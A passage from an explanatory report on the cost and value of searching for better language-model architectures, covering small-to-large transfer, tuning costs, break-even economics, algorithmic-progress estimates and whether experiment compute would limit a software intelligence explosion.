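The gains are modest. The original model averaged 40.25% on seven language tests, and the best new version averaged 41.25%. That version averaged the model's weights over roughly the last 20% of training, a known technique that doesn't change the architecture. The other successes changed either the training algorithm or the way attention encodes the positions of tokens, and only the second kind counts as architecture. The original model may also have been easy to beat, because Peng and colleagues tuned its training settings separately for each small sample but, because of the cost,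 not for full training.

They ran each method once, so a repeat might turn out differently. But both methods used the same original model, and a difference of 13 successes to none is hard to attribute to luck. The result was similar in a second experiment on a model that processes images and text, where 57 of 61 proposals succeeded after screening, compared with 12 of 100 in the direct searches.

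In the same project, agents also searched for better algorithms for training a model to write programs. Two of their algorithms passed the final selection, one with a gain of 6.64%, but both did slightly worse than the original algorithm on 632 new programming problems. Their high scores during the search were probably partly luck, which can happen in a long search.

### Learning from earlier experiments

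Agents could also reduce the number of expensive trials by learning from experiments that others have already run. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to choose settings for large runs after practising on smaller ones. During practice, the agent proposes a configuration, looks up the result in a table of finished experiments instead of training a model, and receives a reward based on how good its choices were. The practice runs use up to 3 billion parameters or 10 billion tokens, and the target runs use up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens.

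The agent chooses only the number of layers, their width, the number of attention heads, the training settings and the data mixture, so it can't invent a new kind of layer. The results in the table took more than a million GPU-hours to produce, or about $2 million at the price used earlier. That expense makes sense if many later projects use the table, but it has to be counted in the cost of a search said to need only a few trials.

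### How much fewer trials would save

Suppose that a company could repeat Peng and colleagues' experiment with a much larger model, one with 70 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, and again needed a budget equal to 70 full training runs. The search would cost about $77 million, 25 times less than the roughly $2 billion needed to train 1,773 candidates.

The cost of a run grows with the square of model size, so doing 25 times fewer runs on the same budget allows models only five times as big. A budget of $100 million would pay for 70 runs of about 80 billion parameters each, compared with 1,773 runs of 16 billion. With frontier models, at about $0.9 billion per run, the search would still cost around $66 billion, more than OpenAI's commitments for all its computing in 2026.

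## Whether results on small models hold on large ones

Every affordable search described so far scores its candidates on models much smaller than the one a company wants to build. If the ranking at small size is wrong, the search can discard the best design early without anyone noticing. The case for searching on small models depends on how often this happens, and researchers disagree about that.

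### How two loss curves can cross

When developers balance model size and data well, the loss of a given design falls with training compute roughly like this:

loss = E + k / C^γ

C is compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant k sets how high the curve starts, and γ sets how fast it falls. Suppose two designs both have E = 1.8, with C measured in units of 10^18 FLOP. Design A has k = 1.5 and γ = 0.10. Design B starts worse, with k = 1.8, but improves faster, with γ = 0.12.

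| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters under the 20-token rule | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 90 million | 3.30 | 3.60 |
| 10^20 | 0.9 billion | 2.75 | 2.84 |
| 10^22 | 9 billion | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 10^24 | 90 billion | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| 10^26 | 900 billion | 2.04 | 2.00 |

A search among 90-million-parameter models would reject B by a wide margin. But at 10^26 FLOP, A would need 6.4 times as much compute to match B.

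Someone who tested both designs at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP would see B's deficit shrink from 0.30 to 0.09 and might guess that B would overtake A. So a ranking can change with size and still be predictable from small experiments. Much of the disagreement comes from treating a change in ranking as proof that small experiments are useless.

### Modifications that failed to transfer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, investigated why hardly anyone used the many published improvements to the transformer. They tested more than 40 of them in the same codebase, on a model with about 220 million parameters. Most gave no real improvement. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, put the number that helped at about five. Narang and colleagues also checked whether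 poor tuning could explain the failures. They tuned one of the failed designs in 25 ways, and it still did worse in 23.

The improvements had mostly failed to carry over from one team's code and tasks to another's, which isn't direct evidence about size. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) studied size directly, comparing ten architectures, including mixture-of-experts models and networks built on convolutions, at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The best architecture changed with scale. But these architectures differ from each other much more than the candidates in most searches do, so their ranking was more likely to change.

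Zhao and colleagues at Tencent repeated Narang's experiment with newer ideas and bigger models. They tested 19 modifications at 1.2 billion parameters and compared average scores on 12 language tests. To measure the noise, they trained the unmodified model three times. Its average score was 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Six modifications beat it by more than two standard deviations, but with 19 comparisons a few could do that by luck. Only two passed a stricter test that allows for the number of comparisons: Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization layers.

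They then trained 12 of the modifications again at 3 billion parameters.

| Modification | Part of the model changed | Gain at 1.2 billion (points) | Gain at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | attention and feed-forward | 0.34 | 1.69 |
| QK-Norm | attention | 0.53 | 1.39 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | attention | 0.23 | 1.18 |
| Selective Attention | attention | 0.45 | 1.07 |
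| Sandwich Norm | normalization | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Softpick | attention | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| ReLU² | feed-forward | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| AttnRes | links between layers | −6.11 | −6.67 |
| Sigmoid Attention | attention | −16.12 | −18.03 |
| HybridNorm | normalization | 0.67 | training failed |
| SSMax | attention | −6.21 | training failed |
| HyperConnections | links between layers | −2.03 | training failed |

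In all nine cases where training succeeded at both sizes, the change either helped at both or hurt at both. But the ranking of the seven helpful changes differed. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few designs. The average gain rose from 0.5 to 1.2 points. Bigger models may benefit more, or the unmodified 3-billion-parameter model may have scored a little low by chance, since Zhao and colleagues trained it only once.

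HybridNorm's training broke down in all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Nothing in its scores at 1.2 billion parameters had suggested this would happen. Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every design, so different settings might have prevented the failures.

The increase in size was also small. Both sets of models were trained on the same 23 billion tokens, so the larger ones used only about 2.5 times as much compute. Even with this small increase, results on the smaller models showed which changes were worth keeping but not which was best.

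The AttnRes and HyperConnections papers report benefits in much larger models. These could be real examples of crossing curves. But Zhao and colleagues could test only a simplified version of HyperConnections, which may be why it failed in their test.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modeling before 2017, depends on compute. They expressed this advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. Their models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters.

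The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain. The later switch to training on more tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

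The figure of 352 is uncertain. Training the largest transformer would take about 10^17 FLOP under the 20-token rule, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extend the curves by a factor of roughly 100,000. They also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap.

They found no such growth for smaller changes. When they undid four later improvements to the transformer, including the way it encodes token positions, the slope of the loss curve barely changed. Most searches in this field look for changes of about this size.

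Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important new design may look modest at first, and that some may even do worse than existing ones until they are trained at scale. Some designs may do worse at first, but the transformer was already about eight times as efficient as the LSTM among the study's smallest models. A search on small models would have chosen it, though it would have underestimated how good it was.

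### Where the largest advances came from

Josephson (2025) makes the stronger claim, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay published by Epoch AI, that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. His team at XLab, a group at the University of Chicago, distinguished compute-independent advances, such as layer normalization, which help models of every size, from compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. Josephson classes the transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 10 to 50 times, and credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of all progress.

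The team's experiments weakly support this. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, tested two compute-dependent changes in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Multi-query attention, in which all the heads in an attention layer share one set of keys and values, had a compute-equivalent gain of 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger. A gain below 1 means that the change wasted compute. For sparse attention, which looks at only some of the earlier tokens, the gain rose from 0.52 to 0.96.

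However, these figures don't match the losses published beside them. In the larger model, both changes reached a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.535 and 3.418, compared with 3.542), so by the study's definition their gains should be at least 1. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent changes also varied with model size. A combination of three of them had a gain of 3.48 in the smaller model and only 1.80 in the larger. The two sizes are too close together to determine which changes depend on scale.

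Another objection is that the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention were all first found with around 10^19 FLOP or less. At the speed assumed earlier, that much compute takes nine GPU-hours and costs less than $20. It is about one fifty-millionth of a frontier run. By Sanderson and colleagues' own figures, the basic transformer of 2017 used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, and a translation system that it matched or beat used 7.7 × 10^19.

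Another reason multi-query attention is a poor example is that it is meant to make a model faster to use, not to lower its loss. In the original 2019 tests, it already cut the time to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Anyone could have calculated the memory savings for a bigger model from the number of attention heads.

A search can use small models if their gains help predict the gains in large ones, even if the two aren't equal. Sanderson and colleagues now accept part of this point. They write that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments, and that "compute-dependent" refers to the scale at which the full benefit appears. Josephson thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips probably give enough signal without constant frontier-size runs.

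The remaining disagreement is about how small an experiment can be. A hundred H100s running for a week provide about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP and cost $34,000. The experiments behind the three famous advances used about 1/1,800 of that compute. Testing 1,773 candidates would cost about $60 million if each test used the larger amount of compute, and about $33,000 if each used the smaller amount.

The famous advances may also be unusually easy cases, because researchers are likely to notice a very large gain at any size. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at a wider set of 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that developers could still have made half of them under a cap of either eight H100s or the total compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He also estimates that among the innovations that took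 significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year. These figures describe the compute developers used, which may be more than they needed.

### Tuning as a hidden cost

Researchers have often found that scaling laws based on small models are unreliable, especially below 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that poor tuning causes most of this unreliability. A small model's loss depends heavily on hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and few researchers try enough settings to find good ones.

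Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, trained models of many sizes with randomly chosen settings and kept the best results at each size. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 million to 134 million, and finally tested them on models with 268 million. Then they repeated the fit as if they had tried fewer settings:

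| Settings tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no visible scaling law |
| 16 | too much noise to fit one reliably |
| 64 | a visible law with weak predictions |
| 256 | an accurate law |

Other choices mattered less. Every way of counting parameters for a scaling law gave a reasonable result, although researchers have long argued over which parameters to include. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training cut the squared error of the predictions by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it.

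Larger models are easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding one such setting, a researcher would need to try about 36 in the smaller model and nine in the larger. Four tries in the smaller model would give a 28% chance.

Comparing architectures takes more precision than a margin of 0.1 bits per character allows. The best two designs in the table from NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Flash* project differ by 1% in perplexity, or about 0.003 bits per character if a token is four or five characters long. The margin is roughly 30 times as wide. A search that tries one setting per candidate on very small models may therefore mostly measure how well each design happens to suit that setting.

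Tuning all 1,773 candidates this thoroughly, with 256 settings each, would take about 454,000 runs. Lourie and colleagues report that a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, so the runs would take at most about 454,000 GPU-hours and cost about $0.9 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is 45 times the GPU-hours ASI-Arch used for its whole exploration stage, even though these models are only a fifth the size of ASI-Arch's.

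It would also cover only the smallest of the four sizes that Lourie and colleagues used to fit their law. Compute per run quadruples each time the model doubles in size, so all four sizes together take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 times as much as the smallest alone, which would raise the upper limit to $77 million. The real cost should be much lower. Under the 20-token rule, the training formula gives a training time of only about six seconds for a 4-million-parameter model and a cost of $140,000 for the entire search. But ASI-Arch's small models took about 50 times as long as the formula predicts, and at that rate the search would cost around $7 million.

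Testing every candidate with the same settings and tuning only the best takes less compute, but it would miss designs that need unusual settings. A new kind of layer is more likely to need them than a small variation on an old one, so this method biases the search toward familiar designs.

### The placement of normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on the question of where to place a transformer's normalization layers, which had taken the field almost three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers inside the network to keep them in a steady range. The original transformer placed them after each attention or feed-forward layer (post-norm), but nearly everyone now places them before (pre-norm) because that makes training more stable.

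They trained pre-norm models with 128 random settings at each of three sizes (4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters). They trained post-norm models with about 512 settings at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. All of this took less compute than five training runs of a billion-parameter model, and would cost about $1,000 by the formula used earlier.

Before comparing the loss curves, they checked whether the comparison would be fair. Both designs had probably come close to their lowest possible loss, though post-norm needed more tries. Larger pre-norm models were clearly easier to tune than small ones, while larger post-norm models were only slightly easier. On several simple language tasks, models with the same loss scored about the same regardless of design, so loss was a fair measure of quality.

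Lourie and colleagues found that pre-norm had the better loss curve over the sizes they tested. Their predictions for larger sizes depended on what they assumed about E, the loss that remains with unlimited compute. When they let each design have its own E, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually won, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both shared the same E. They chose pre-norm, partly because a design that is hard to tune does worse in practice even if it is better in theory.

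This matches the field's earlier choice, which is encouraging, but Lourie and colleagues knew the answer in advance. Their small models also didn't show whether the curves cross, so the researchers needed other evidence to choose.

### How far a fitted curve can reach

E is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are still far above it. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at four small sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data, but the estimates of E varied widely. At large scale most of the loss is E, so errors in estimating E cause most of the error in the predicted loss.

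In the example at the start of this section, designs A and B differ by 0.04 at 10^26 FLOP. An error of 0.05 in either design's estimated E could reverse the ranking, even if the rest of the curve were exactly right.

The law did predict well at 268 million parameters, which is eight times the largest size used to fit it and takes 64 times the compute. But a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses nearly 60 million times as much compute as the 268-million-parameter model would if trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the design with the lowest predicted loss. They put more trust in the trend near the data and in whether the design gets easier to tune as it grows.

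Their method also assumes that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. Zhao and colleagues found exceptions. In their tests at 1.2 billion parameters, Sigmoid Attention had a loss 2.4% above the unmodified model's and scored 16 points lower on the language tests. SSMax had a loss 3.0% above the unmodified model's but scored only 6 points lower. Both change how attention weights are calculated, which an architecture search might also propose. Searches should probably also test abilities directly, at a size where models score above chance.

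### Testing at five budgets

*ArchSpace* proposes a standard way to compare designs across sizes. Researchers train each design at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and fit a scaling law to the results. A design counts as an improvement if its loss curve is better than the existing design's over part of the range. Researchers then test the most promising designs in a longer run, training models with a billion parameters on 160 billion tokens.

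*ArchSpace* offers three levels of tuning for the first stage. The costs below use the same prices as before.

| Tuning | Runs per design | Cost per design | Cost of 1,773 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the existing design's size and settings | 5 | $270 | $0.5 million |
| Search for the best model size at each budget | 20–30 | $1,100–$1,600 | $2–3 million |
| Also try 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size | 320–480 | $17,000–$26,000 | $31–46 million |

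Batch size is the amount of text the model processes before each update. The level that uses the least compute works best for designs similar to the existing one, since they are likely to need similar settings.

So far the project has published results for two existing architectures, based on the open models Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. Both are hybrids that use full attention in a quarter of their layers. The fitted laws predicted the loss of larger models to within 0.5%, at budgets up to about ten times the largest used for fitting.

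These predictions are very accurate, but the losses of similar designs can differ by less than the prediction error. The two best designs in the *Nemotron-Flash* comparison differ by about 0.3% in loss. For the largest models, the predicted loss was 0.31% too high for Qwen3.5 and 0.49% too low for OLMo3, so the errors wouldn't cancel out in a comparison of the two.

Predictions were less accurate for the longer test, in which the models trained on well over 100 tokens per parameter. The law overestimated Qwen3.5's loss by 1.5%, and the best learning rate was 3.6 times the predicted one. The learning rate error would have done little harm, because all 11 combinations the researchers tried gave losses within 1% of the best. This fits Lourie and colleagues' finding that larger models are less sensitive to their settings.

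The researchers also found that the ranking of runs can change late in training. Lower learning rates gave a lower loss for most of the run, but a higher learning rate gave the lowest loss after the final phase, when the rate is reduced. A search that stops runs early could therefore choose the wrong settings, and perhaps the wrong design.

### A test that would settle the question

Most existing studies, including STAR and ASI-Arch, enlarge only the designs that did best at small size. These experiments can show that a chosen design still does well when enlarged, but not whether a rejected one would have done better. Zhao and colleagues retrained some of the designs that had done poorly, but only at 2.5 times the size.

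A better test would start with about 30 varied designs, including about ten that perform poorly on the smallest models. Researchers would tune each one carefully at the five ArchSpace budgets and publish a prediction of how the designs will rank at 10 billion parameters. They would then train all 30 at that size, three times each, and compare the results with the prediction. At the prices used here, the small runs would cost up to $0.8 million and the large ones $2 million. The total is about 2% of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year.

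The designs that move from the bottom of the ranking to the top would be the most informative. If there were hardly any, or if the trend across the five budgets had predicted them, a search on small models would be fairly safe at that scale. If there were many and the trend had not predicted them, the sceptics would be right that small experiments miss important designs. Researchers should also make a second prediction from the smallest budget alone, because many searches test their candidates at only one size.

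Even this test would use at most 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP per model, and a frontier run uses about 40,000 times as much. The largest AI companies may already have better evidence, since they routinely use scaling laws to test designs before a big run. But as *ArchSpace* points out, they rarely publish which ideas they abandoned or why.

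## How much a better architecture is worth

Even when a search picks the right design, it is worth running only if the design saves more money than was spent on the search. The saving depends on how much computing a company later does with the design, so a search that pays for itself at one company can lose money at another.

### The break-even condition

A search pays for itself if:

search cost < (fraction of training saved × training bill) + (fraction of serving saved × serving bill)

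A better architecture can save money on every later model that uses it, so the cost of the search should be compared with the total compute bill for those models. Suppose a search costs $20 million, about the price of training 1,773 candidates with 7 billion parameters. To recover that cost, the new design has to save 4% if the company will spend $500 million on training, but only 0.4% if the bill is $5 billion, which is what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024.

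Researchers usually report an efficiency gain as a multiple, such as 1.2 times. The fraction saved is 1 − 1/gain, so a gain of 1.04 saves just under 4% and a gain of 2 saves half. If the design has only an even chance of keeping its advantage at full size, the saving has to be twice as large, or 8% of the $500 million bill.

Small improvements in loss can be worth more than they seem, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The best two designs in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Flash* comparison differ by 1% in perplexity, which is about 0.01 in loss. Gundlach and colleagues put the loss that no amount of compute can remove at 1.9 for their data, and they list published scaling exponents from about 0.09 to 0.15. With those values, a developer using the second-best design would need 6% to 10% more compute to match the best one. On a $500 million training bill, the better design would save $30 million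 to $50 million, more than the $20 million cost of the search, provided that the difference is real and holds at full size. The calculation is rough because it uses constants from other datasets.

Searches that start from a trained model meet this condition much more easily. Puzzle roughly doubled the speed of a 70-billion-parameter model for at most about $50,000 of training, so the search pays for itself if serving the original model would have cost more than $100,000.

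### Savings from faster code

A company can also reduce its training bill without changing the architecture. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which Gemini models write programs, automatic tests score them, and an evolutionary algorithm picks the ones to build on. The agent found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This made one important operation in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up about 4% to 5% of the training time.

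AlphaEvolve found a more efficient order for the chips to do the same multiplication. Gemini's architecture didn't change, since it kept the same layers and connections. A 1% saving is worth $5 million on a $500 million bill and $50 million on a $5 billion one.

That wouldn't justify a $20 million search for the smaller company under the break-even condition. But a search for faster code should cost far less, because the program can time each attempt and check its output without training a model. It can also test the code on matrices as large as the real model's, which avoids extrapolating from small models.

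### How fast training becomes more efficient

Whether 4% is a demanding target depends on how fast training is improving anyway. Researchers measure this by how much less compute developers need each year to train a model of the same ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests.

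*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, a gain of about 3 times a year. It fitted a scaling law to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which each parameter and each training token counts for more every year. The compute required for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This estimate covers only pre-training, can't separate better algorithms from better data, and assumes that all developers have equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the method, argues that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

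*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The researchers behind it combined the results of many tests into one capability score per model and used this formula:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential converts this into a saving of compute:

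yearly gain = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The wide range comes mostly from k, because if compute helps only a little, better software must explain more of the observed progress. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two generations gave yearly gains of 5 and 4 times, and the third gave 20 times. They couldn't explain the difference and are more suspicious of the third figure.

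The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach a given test score falls after the first model reaches it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimates this rate for models from 2023 to 2025. The median across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. These estimates are unstable, as individual score levels gave anything from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The author's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 200.

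Catching up is easier than advancing because later developers know that a result is possible and can train small models on the outputs of bigger ones. They may also tune their models to the tests, or give them reasoning training, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. A company trying to build the most capable model yet can't rely on most of these advantages, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to what a new architecture would be worth to it.

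Anson Ho, who worked on the first of these estimates, gives his own in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for Epoch AI. He thinks efficiency improves about tenfold a year when post-training (the later stages, such as reinforcement learning) is included, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Even at the older rate of threefold a year, the field gains 4% in about two weeks. But an architecture search can find only one kind of improvement, and Ho doubts that architecture explains most of the total. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly rate would make it about a million times as efficient, and the two models' architectures look too similar to explain most of that gain.

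### Architecture and data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data is the main source of algorithmic progress. His clearest example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 although its architecture and training setup are almost identical. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic math, code and factual questions, which resemble the tests that developers use. Millidge bases his claim on experience in the field rather than measurements, and he suggested testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data with equal compute.

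Patel and Han (2026) did much the same in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public dataset and one published training recipe, starting with GPT-2's and ending with that of OLMo-2, an open research model. They trained small models on different combinations of dataset and recipe, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

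| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

Besides architecture, the recipes include training methods such as the learning rate schedule and the algorithm that updates the parameters, so architecture accounts for only part of the 3.7.

The last row is also much lower than 44 times, the product of the other two rows. For someone who already has the 2025 data, the 2025 recipe adds only about 25%, though noise in the tests makes that figure rough. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap between improvements to the model. The gains they measured separately multiply to 21.7 times, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 times. A company that multiplies the published gains of several new designs will probably overestimate its savings.

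Still, a gain of 1.24 times a year would save 19% of a training bill, and the $20 million search needs to save only 4% of a $500 million bill to break even. But the 19% came from a year of work by the whole field, and a single search would have to produce about a fifth of that saving on its own.

The experiment probably undervalues architecture. Patel and Han trained only very small models, so their tests miss the benefits of changes to the transformer that mainly keep long training runs stable or reduce the memory a model needs in use. They think model research mattered most because it made bigger training runs possible. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from a wider range of text. Most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same collection of web pages, so the gains from data selection are limited.

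Millidge thinks architecture can still be improved. He says developers mostly enlarged the same designs from 2022 to 2024 but have made bigger changes since then, including DeepSeek's compressed form of attention and the design of Google's Gemma 3n.

### Rare large changes

A yearly average can also hide how uneven the gains are. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the smaller changes each improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. Ho and colleagues estimate a much smaller gain from the transformer, a factor of 7.2 (with a range of 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20% of the total. The estimates differ mainly because Gundlach and colleagues let the transformer's advantage grow with scale. By either estimate, the transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress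 or more.

If an architecture's advantage grows with scale, it can grow quickly each year without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year simply because developers keep training with more compute. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at about 2 times. A company that already uses transformers can't repeat the growing gain over LSTMs by searching for small variations on transformers.

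Ho gives one reason to doubt that scale explains everything. Models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this improvement more easily.

### What a small chance of a large gain is worth

The break-even condition gives a different answer once it includes the possibility of a rare, large improvement. Suppose that the $20 million search has a 95% chance of finding a design that saves 2% of a $500 million training bill, and a 5% chance of finding one that saves half:

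expected saving = 0.95 × $10 million + 0.05 × $250 million = $22 million

The search is barely worth its cost, even though it loses $10 million 19 times out of 20. The expected saving would be less than $20 million if the chance of the large gain were below about 4.2%, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely.

Counting only savings also undervalues the largest gains, because a company can't save more than its whole bill:

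| Gain in efficiency | Fraction saved | Saving on a $500 million bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01× | 1% | $5 million |
| 1.24× | 19% | $97 million |
| 2× | 50% | $250 million |
| 7.2× | 86% | $431 million |
| 352× | 99.7% | $499 million |

A company that found an architecture 7.2 times as efficient would probably keep spending $500 million and train a model that would otherwise have cost $3.6 billion. If it would have paid that much for the model, the discovery is worth $3.1 billion to it, and a 1% chance of making the discovery is worth $31 million, enough to justify the $20 million search.

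But even 1% may be too high for the searches that companies can run today. The transformer has remained the standard design since 2017 despite much effort to replace it. A search that only rearranges attention and feed-forward layers can't discover an alternative to both, and even ASI-Arch's agents mostly recombined familiar parts.

A company with a $5 billion compute bill doesn't need to rely on such a discovery, since an ordinary saving of 2% would be worth $100 million. If the bill were $500 million, the same percentage would save $10 million, only half the cost of the search, so the decision would depend on the probability of such a discovery, which the company can only guess.

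## Whether the cost of experiments would limit AI that improves itself

An AI system that could do research might design a better architecture for itself. To find out whether the design is better, it would usually have to train and test a successor, which takes chips and time however clever the designer is. Some forecasters therefore expect the cost of experiments to hold back self-improving AI, even if the thinking behind them becomes almost free.

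People who argue that the cost of experiments would limit self-improving AI are arguing mainly against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone while the number of chips stays fixed. Software here means everything except the chips, including architectures, training methods and data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies advanced AI, explains the idea with a simple model. In the model, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after enough papers the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling takes more papers than the last because the easy discoveries come first.

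| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if they triple each time | Months | Papers needed, if they grow by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers triples each time, progress slows. If it grows by only 50%, progress speeds up so much that the model projects infinite progress after eight months, though real software would reach physical limits first. The AI workforce could be large from the start, since the chips that train a frontier model today could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

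In this model, papers need only researchers. Real AI research also needs experiments.

### The bottleneck argument

Epoch AI writes in a post that if research effort and experiments are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other, "any software-driven acceleration could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) summarize the argument as a claim that self-improvement "will fizzle" without more research compute. Josephson argues from the history of algorithms that a software intelligence explosion is less likely if the most important advances need a lot of compute to demonstrate their value.

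Tom Davidson disagrees with the argument that the compute needed for experiments would limit self-improving AI, but he sets it out in detail in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to the argument, machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to know what works, and extra AI researchers can improve the planning of those experiments only up to a point. Perfectly planned experiments might still produce very fast progress, but the sceptic answers that discoveries get harder to find, so the same number of experiments yields less each year.

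Even if the sceptics are right, progress wouldn't stop. It would slow to roughly the pace at which compute grows.

### A speed limit borrowed from economics

Epoch AI's version of the argument uses a standard formula for how two inputs combine. Applied to AI research, with each input set to 1 today and equally important, it is:

speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × research effort^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ is negative when the inputs are complements. In that case, if compute stays at 1 and research effort grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero and the speed cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ). Economists usually express this with the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

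| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the research effort | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 13 | 102 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which two economists had estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Under that assumption, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make progress only about six times as fast as it is today.

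Davidson gives several reasons not to apply factory data to AI research. In most such studies the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Elasticity estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies reorganize their work around whichever input has become plentiful. Finally, AI researchers can test an idea on a smaller model, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

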